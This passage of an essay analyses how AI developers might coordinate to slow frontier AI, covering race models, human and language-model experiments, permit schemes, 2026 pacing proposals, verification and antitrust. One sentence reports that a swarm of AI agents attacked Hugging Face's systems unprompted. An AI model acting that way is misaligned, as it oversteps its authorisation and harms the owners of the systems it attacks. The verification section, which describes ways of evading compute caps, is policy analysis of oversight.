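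A small change to Tan's example shows how much depends on this. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer research continues. Suppose that when a state holds back, its rival takes slightly longer to deploy AGI, and that this delay raises the probability of safe AGI from 0.8 to 0.85. The expected loss from following is then 0.15D instead of 0.2D, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. The value above which a state prefers to lead rises from 12.5 to 18.75 if D is 100, and to 75 if D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe now restrains the race, though still far less than a planner would.

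Tan's model also resembles the pause-or-build game more than its conclusions suggest. In the suicide region, each state wants to deploy if the other is about to, but would rather that nobody deployed than deploy alone. The game there is therefore a Stag Hunt, with mutual waiting as a second equilibrium. The suicide region is also the range in which a pause agreement could hold, so a larger D widens both. Tan sets mutual waiting aside, arguing that the race is already under way and that each side assumes the other is accelerating.

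The same assumption explains why the two works draw opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. The post compares the AI race to a nuclear standoff, in which each side refrains from striking if it expects the other to refrain. Tan contrasts the two, because a state that doesn't strike survives, while a state that doesn't deploy AGI still faces the consequences of its rival's AGI. But a state that doesn't strike survives only because its rival doesn't strike either. If each side could be sure that the other wasn't about to deploy, the comparison would hold for AI. Tan's result is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a secretive race, and Fudenberg and Koh's for a period in which firms can watch each other and change course.

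### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race online for money. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. The table gives the points a player earned in a round.

| Own choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
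|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

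If players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, their expected totals for a race of average length, with a maximum risk of p, would be:

| Own strategy | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Both players get more from mutual safety than from mutual unsafety once the maximum risk, p, is above 0.13. But mutual safety is an equilibrium only above 0.515, where the payoff from switching to unsafety, 121.6(1 − p), falls below the 59 from staying safe. Mutual unsafety stops being an equilibrium above 0.921, where the payoff from staying unsafe, 68(1 − p), falls below the 5.4 from switching to safety. Both are therefore equilibria when p is 0.6 or 0.9. The peak of the potential function moves from mutual unsafety to mutual safety at about 0.66, so it is at mutual unsafety in the first case and mutual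 safety in the second.

These thresholds no longer hold if players can respond to each other. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then copies their rival will finish half a step ahead of a player who always chooses Safe, at almost no risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At the 90 percent risk level, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other.

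Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A person's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

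The best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same were more than twice as high. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but that result barely reached statistical significance, and it reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

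The experiment also leaves out shared risk, the feature on which the models disagree. A setback hurts only the winner, so participants can stay safe by falling behind, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the loser too. The results therefore can't show whether a shared danger cancels out of people's decisions, as Tan argues. They do suggest that people respond strongly to a rival's visible choices, which a strategy like pacing requires. The races were short and the stakes small, and the researchers added the 10 percent group only after seeing that people weren't behaving as their first model predicted.

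### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. Each of five models played against a copy of itself ten times at each level of risk, for a total of 150 two-player races. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe, alongside the figures for people from the second round on.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
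|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5, which Pham and colleagues tested separately, chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Neither the AI models in the table nor people come close to the theoretical prediction, which comes from a version of Fernández Domingos and Han's model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The predicted rate of Unsafe play is 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest.

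An average can also hide how different the players are. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but individual people differed from one another far more than copies of any one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three.

Telling a model that its company's executive was risk-seeking rather than risk-averse raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone using language models to predict how real developers would race could therefore get almost any answer by changing a sentence in the prompt.

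Adding competitors didn't have the steady effect that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would suggest. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. This is weak evidence against their model, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and prompt length, and each combination of language model, risk and group size had only ten races.

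It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 questions on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. The models in the table may have done better, but their choices alone can't show whether they were weighing the risk or following a habit.

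## How caps, shares and payments set weights in AI coordination

A rule that slows AI developers has to settle how much each one slows and who pays for it. It therefore sets how much each developer's interests count, whether or not the people who wrote it thought about weights. Suppose one unit of utility is worth $1 billion to each of the two developers, so a payment between them leaves their total utility unchanged.

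### Charges

If a regulator charges each developer for the harm it does to the other, Developer 1 pays 3 per unit of speed and Developer 2 pays 1. Developer 1 then runs at a speed of 6 and Developer 2 at 4, the speeds that a planner with equal welfare weights would choose.

The charges depend on the weights. A regulator who multiplied Developer 2's utility by ρ would charge 3ρ per unit to Developer 1 and 1/ρ per unit to Developer 2. With ρ = 1/2, the charges are 1.5 and 2, and the speeds are 7.5 and 3, respectively. Anyone who knows the harms can therefore work backwards from the charges to the weights. A charge of 1.5 on Developer 1, for example, means that the regulator counts a dollar lost by Developer 2 as 50 cents.

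The charges of 3 and 1 bring in 18 + 4 = 22. After paying, Developer 1 has 14 and Developer 2 has −10, compared with 35.5 and −14.5 without regulation. If the regulator returns half of the revenue to each as a fixed sum, they end up with 25 and 1. Developer 1 would support the charges only if it got back at least 21.5 of the 22. (The refunds can't depend on speed, or they would undo the charges.)

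### Permits

Suppose the regulator caps total speed at 10 and issues ten permits that the developers can trade, each good for one unit of speed. The permit price settles at 2, the shadow price found earlier for this cap, and the speeds settle at (7, 3). Who holds the permits at first doesn't affect this result, because a developer that uses a free permit gives up the 2 it could have sold it for. Both developers face the same price, so the burden weights, which divide the strain of a shared limit, are equal.

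But the initial allocation decides who gains, since each permit is worth 2 to whoever receives it. If each developer starts with 5, Developer 1 has to buy 2 more and ends up with 31.5, which is 4 less than without an agreement. If Developer 1 starts with 8 and Developer 2 with 2, Developer 1 sells one permit and each developer is better off by 2 than without an agreement. Both gain only if Developer 1 starts with more than 7 permits and fewer than 9.

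The next table compares some common rules. The third column shows the ρ at which a planner would choose the rule's split as the developers' actual speeds, if the planner had to keep total speed at 10 and couldn't move money. The last column shows how much Developers 1 and 2 gain or lose compared with no agreement if they can trade.

| Rule | Permits | Implied ρ | Change with trading |
|---|---|---|---|
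| Equal shares | 5, 5 | 1.67 | −4, +8 |
| Past activity, or equal percentage cuts | 6.4, 3.6 | 0.81 | −1.1, +5.1 |
| Equal cuts in speed | 7, 3 | 0.6 | 0, +4 |
| Equal gains | 8, 2 | 0.33 | +2, +2 |
| Auction, with the government keeping the money | 7, 3 (bought) | 0.6 | −14, −2 |

Equal shares favour Developer 2, which is slower and would give up nothing if the permits fixed the speeds. Shares based on past activity usually favour whoever is ahead, but here they still leave Developer 1 slightly worse off, because Developer 2 gets most of the benefit of a slowdown. In an auction, Developer 1 pays 14 and Developer 2 pays 6, so the result favours whoever the government spends the 20 on. If the government returns 10 to each, the result is the same as with equal shares.

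Equal percentage cuts and shares by past activity are equivalent if they use the same baseline, since both reduce speeds of 9 and 5 by 29 percent. The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of rule. If the regulator uses an earlier year, when Developer 2 was just starting and the speeds were 9 and 1, Developer 1 gets nine permits and the whole gain from the agreement. If the regulator announces a future baseline, developers have a reason to speed up before the cap begins. Developer 1 loses 0.5 once by running at 10 instead of 9 in the baseline year, but gets permits worth an extra 0.48 in every year of the cap.

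The price of 2 also assumes that each developer acts as though its own speed still changed the total, although the cap has fixed it. This assumption suits a large market better than one with two traders. If both developers realised that the total was fixed, Developer 2 would demand the full value of its own speed, 8 − x2, and Developer 1 would pay up to 10 − x1. These amounts are equal at (6, 4), where the price doubles to 4, so the initial allocation of permits matters even more.

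### How emissions schemes divided the permits

Governments have had to make these choices for pollution. When the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, it gave away nearly all the permits and held back less than 3 percent for auction. It shared out the free permits mainly in proportion to the fuel each plant had burned from 1985 to 1987. Because those years had passed, nobody could burn more coal to get a bigger share. Congress also gave extra permits to plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, which burned a lot of high-sulphur coal.

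In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries set their limits as percentage changes from their 1990 emissions, but the percentages came from bargaining. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 and Japan 6, while Australia obtained an increase of 8. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Its emissions had since collapsed along with the Soviet economy, so it received a large surplus that it could sell without cutting emissions. The European Union then divided its target among its members, largely by wealth. Luxembourg had to cut by 28 percent, while Portugal could increase by 27.

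When the European carbon market opened in 2005, governments gave away at least 95 percent of the permits. They relied partly on companies' own forecasts and issued more permits than companies needed, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007. Electricity companies, meanwhile, raised their prices to reflect the value of permits they had received for free. Since 2013 most power stations have had to buy their permits, but many factories that face foreign competition still get free ones, based on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product.

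In all three cases, the allocation served mainly to win the consent of those who could have blocked the scheme, and auctions became common only once a scheme was running. AI developers could probably extract similar terms. But a baseline from several years ago suits coal plants, which change slowly, much better than AI companies, because it would give almost nothing to a developer that started last year.

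### The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the ability to slow down, but did not specify how much to slow down or who should do so.

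Earlier that summer, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government to have the power to block any that failed. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

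His plan has three steps, which bind different parties:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This binds nobody until they agree, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.
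3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) recounts how Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles.

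Dario Amodei's rivals responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators and didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Two companies had therefore promised to take the first step, but nobody had agreed to a particular speed.

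The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for pacing were just an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

### The US government's position

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution"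 crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

The accord requires checks on how companies develop AI, but companies can comply without slowing down. The administration has since become somewhat firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

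### Where things stand in December 2026

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by about six weeks.

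*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
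|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

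Congress has three major bills before it, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the differences:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
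- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, put heavier duties on larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules, whereas none of the current bills would override stronger state laws. Amodei, too, now says federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can build on. In October, Hashim had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill that was weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). The current bills' prospects may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

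### What the proposals limit, and whom they favour

The most detailed proposal for a cap is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026). It would let each company use at most 15 percent of its computing power for research that improves capabilities, leaving the rest for serving customers, safety research and other uses. In their example of a company today, capabilities research uses 64 percent. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They don't think that is enough, and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

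| Proposal | Quantity limited | How the burden falls | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None yet | Left open | Tools still to be developed |
| Embedded evaluators | None | On each company that takes part | Evaluators inside the company |
| Agreement among democracies | Rate of unchecked progress | For companies and governments to negotiate | Embedded evaluators |
| Global speed limit | Rate of recursive self-improvement | For governments to negotiate | An open problem |
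| White House Accord | None | Same four layers for each signatory | Internal and outside auditors, board committee |
| Waiting period | Days before a new model can help build the next | Same number of days, but only for models that advance the frontier | Records of what each model does |
| Compute cap | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Same percentage for each company | Logs and an independent auditor |
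| Bills in Congress | Release of models found to be dangerous | On developers of the most advanced models | Evaluations under a new regulator |

Only the waiting period and the compute cap come with numbers, and both favour some companies over others. A 15 percent cap allows each company capabilities research in proportion to its total computing power. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for this research, and one with 100,000 could use 15,000. This favours large incumbents, much as shares based on past activity do, and it also favours companies that already use most of their chips to serve customers. A company that now spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research would have to cut that research by about three quarters, and one that spends 30 percent would have to cut it by half. Because the cap is a percentage, it doesn't limit total capabilities research,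 which could double if every company doubled its chips.

A waiting period favours followers because it delays the leader by 14 or 60 days with each new model but does not delay a company that is catching up with existing capabilities. For the two developers, this is like asking only Developer 1 to slow down, which implies a large ρ if the delay is long.

A company that slows down alone also acts as if it had chosen a weight. If Developer 1 alone goes from 9 to 8, it loses 0.5 and saves Developer 2 a loss of 3. A planner with ρ = 1/3 would choose that speed for Developer 1. But the company may have other motives. Amodei argues that responsible practices help Anthropic to recruit, and that rivals copy them for the same reason. If so, some restraint benefits the company enough to offset its loss, and is weak evidence of how much the company cares about anyone else.

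China is the largest party outside all the current commitments. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Until there is a global agreement, American companies would therefore do all the slowing down, capped at the size of their lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects even this limited slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had already argued in August that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible for a country following closely behind, but less so as Chinese companies do more of their own research.

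During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used two methods to divide limits on their weapons. In 1972 they froze their land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing numbers, about 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet, which divided the limit by past activity. Many in Congress objected to the lower American number and demanded equal limits in future, and the treaty the two countries signed in 1979 set the same overall ceiling for both. In AI negotiations, a freeze would favour the United States and equal ceilings would favour China.

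### Benefits in return for restraint

A developer that loses from a cap might accept it in return for money, technology or a share of later profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits that are enormous by the standards of the world economy. O'Keefe later proposed "Chips for Peace", under which leading countries would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and control who gets advanced chips. He based it on the nuclear bargain of the 1950s and 1960s, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with nuclear power.

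In the simple example, most of the money should go from Developer 2 to Developer 1. Developer 2 could pay Developer 1 to slow from 9 to 6. Slowing would lower Developer 1's payoff by 4.5 and raise Developer 2's by 9, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both. Developer 1 could also pay Developer 2 to slow from 5 to 4, but that would raise Developer 1's payoff by only 1 and lower Developer 2's by 0.5. It makes more sense for the leader to share in a race for a single prize, as in Tan's model, because a follower that expects part of the winnings has less reason to rush.

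The record of such bargains is mixed. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer ones the extra cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and allowed them ten more years to do it. Nearly every country met its obligations. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. The oil came, often late, but the reactors were never finished. American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed.

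The ozone fund paid for specific equipment as each country replaced it, so neither side had to trust the other for long. A promise to share the profits of advanced AI is much weaker, because the follower has to hold back now and the winner pays later, when it may be too powerful for anyone to compel. Sharing technology instead of money avoids the wait but can help the recipient race. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips, which rules out probably the most attractive benefit it could offer.

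Payments for restraint also reward the ability to do harm. If the leading developers paid potential entrants to stay out of the race, more companies would have an incentive to look as if they were about to enter. A fixed list of recipients would prevent this, but would exclude people who are exposed to the risks and cannot add to them.

### What verification has to measure

Good verification can show that developers are keeping to a cap, but not that the cap is worth having. If total speed did no harm, the two developers would run at speeds of 10 and 8 and get a combined payoff of 82. A perfectly enforced cap of 10 on their total speed would reduce that payoff to at most 66. The discussion below therefore covers only what it takes for a cap to hold, if one is adopted.

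Under tradeable permits at a price of 2, a developer saves 2 for each unit of speed it hides, because it can sell the permit or avoid buying it. To deter this, the fine per hidden unit times the chance of detection must be more than 2. If auditors find a quarter of hidden units, the fine must be more than 8. Under the charges of 3 and 1, Developer 1 saves three times as much per hidden unit as Developer 2, so auditors should watch it more closely or fine it more. In the American sulphur scheme, the expected fine was well above the permit price, because power stations had to fit monitors that measured emissions continuously and the automatic fine was $2,000 a ton, when permits usually sold for under $200.

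Nobody has a monitor for the speed of AI development, so regulators would have to measure a proxy. Larsen and Dean propose computing power. Each company would log every task that runs on its chips, including who ran it, which chips it used and how long it ran. The company would then classify the tasks by whether they contribute to capabilities, convert different chips to a common unit and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the results.

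Classification would be the hardest part, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, but they admit that there is no crisp definition and that many cases would be borderline. Under a cap of 15 percent, a company that relabelled 5 percent of its computing power as safety research could do a third more capabilities research than allowed. In their example, 7 percent of the chips are idle, and a company that falsely reported that share as idle could exceed the cap by almost half. Auditors would also need a complete list of the company's chips, including rented ones, because they couldn't detect work in a data centre that was left out of the logs.

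Even an accurate count of computing power would not measure progress. If better methods doubled what a company could achieve with each chip, a fixed amount of computing power would allow twice as much effective research. A regulator who wanted to hold progress steady would have to keep lowering the cap or test the models directly. Tests can miss abilities, though, and usually come after a model has been trained.

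A waiting period requires different evidence. An auditor has to know when training ended, whether the new model is significantly better than the last, and whether anyone has used it for capabilities research since. Only someone with access to internal systems could find this out, which is one reason Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. They would need to report quickly as well as accurately, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down if a company can race for long enough before its rival notices.

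Employee-like access is much harder to imagine between rival countries, since each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. The missile treaties of the 1970s avoided this problem by limiting launchers, because satellites could see silos but not how many missiles were in storage. An AI treaty might likewise have to limit large data centres, which satellites can find by their size and power supply, even though governments would care much more about what the models inside could do.

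## Who is counted in the joint objective

The joint objective u1 + ρu2 contains only the two developers' utilities. Everyone else, including the developers' customers and people in countries with no AI developers, has a weight of zero whatever the value of ρ. A pact can therefore be efficient and fair between its members and still be bad for other people.

Suppose a third party has utility u3 = −2(x1 + x2), measured in the same unit as the developers' utilities. Each unit of Developer 1's speed now lowers the others' combined utility by 3 + 2 = 5, and each unit of Developer 2's speed lowers the others' combined utility by 1 + 2 = 3. A planner who weights all three parties equally slows each developer until its own marginal gain from speed equals the loss to the others, so 9 − x1 = 5 and 5 − x2 = 3. The best speeds fall from (6, 4) to (4, 2).

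| Speeds | u1 | u2 | u3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, (9, 5) | 35.5 | −14.5 | −28 | −7 |
| Best for the two developers, (6, 4) | 32 | −6 | −20 | 6 |
| Best for all three, (4, 2) | 26 | −4 | −12 | 10 |

The third party does better at (6, 4) than with no agreement, although the developers gave it no weight. It benefits only because it happens to want them to slow down too.

Suppose the third party gains 2 per unit of speed, as patients might if faster AI brought new medicines sooner. The speeds that maximise the combined utility of all three are then (8, 6), for a total of 14, the same total as with no agreement. A pact at (6, 4) raises the developers' combined utility by 5 but lowers the third party's by 8. The pact is too slow if the third party gains anything from speed, and it is worse for the three combined than no pact if the gain is more than 1.25 per unit.

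### Cartels

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit competition among themselves. A successful cartel maximises a joint objective, its members' total profit, in which buyers have no weight. Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price of 12 minus their total output. Buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they pay.

| | Output | Price | Combined profit | Buyers' gain |
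|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose separately | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Cartel | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |

The cartel gains 4 and buyers lose 14. The firms have solved their coordination problem, and society would be better off if they hadn't.

A pact to slow AI has the same form as a cartel, since rivals agree to produce less than they would separately. Whether it does more good than harm depends largely on whether outsiders want more or less of the product. Most people have reasons to want both, because they use AI and are exposed to its risks. Antitrust law mainly considers them as customers.

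### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them.

Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies these rules to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, developers stop work on a type of model when tests show it has dangerous capabilities.

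| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Each company signs with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Intermediate, with some case for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

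An effective agreement among AI companies to pause is also easier to prosecute. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also prove that the companies have an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because its catastrophic risks fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

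Joint safety testing and sharing accident reports are much less risky. A 1993 law already guarantees that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests extending the law to pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest.

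European Union law is more permissive, at least on paper. It bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

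The Dutch competition authority was stricter in 2015, when it assessed an agreement to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It found that shoppers would pay an extra 82 cents per kilogram for improvements that cost €1.46, and concluded that the agreement didn't qualify. The chickens' welfare counted only as far as shoppers were willing to pay for it. The case for an AI pause might be stronger, since customers are among those at risk, but companies would have to estimate the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

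### The dispute in 2026

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between AI companies. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

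As subscribers, the plaintiffs resemble the third party that gains from speed. But their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Officials have been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the government to issue guidance, for example by telling companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission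 (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into new ones.

### Does a slowdown protect incumbents?

Many critics think the companies want protection from competition. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, claims that AI companies lose money with every new customer, and lose more with each generation of models. On this view, a moratorium would rescue them from a race they can't afford. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he adds that the biggest American companies would love to stop competing with one another and be protected from China. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

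FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar charge, although he said it was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He said that companies seeking new regulations wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was especially suspicious when they also asked for an antitrust exemption.

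Regulation can have this effect. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends all of it. Exempting small companies would help, but they can still build something dangerous.

However, a company's self-interest doesn't show that a pact is bad for others. Companies seldom volunteer for agreements that harm them, so both good pacts and bad ones usually benefit their members. In the first version of the example, the developers gain a combined 5 by moving from (9, 5) to (6, 4), and the third party gains 8. Critics need to show that outsiders lose, as happens in the second version.

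The US administration has also made nearly the opposite argument. President Trump asked why AI leaders wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption, which would be odd if an exemption were the whole point.

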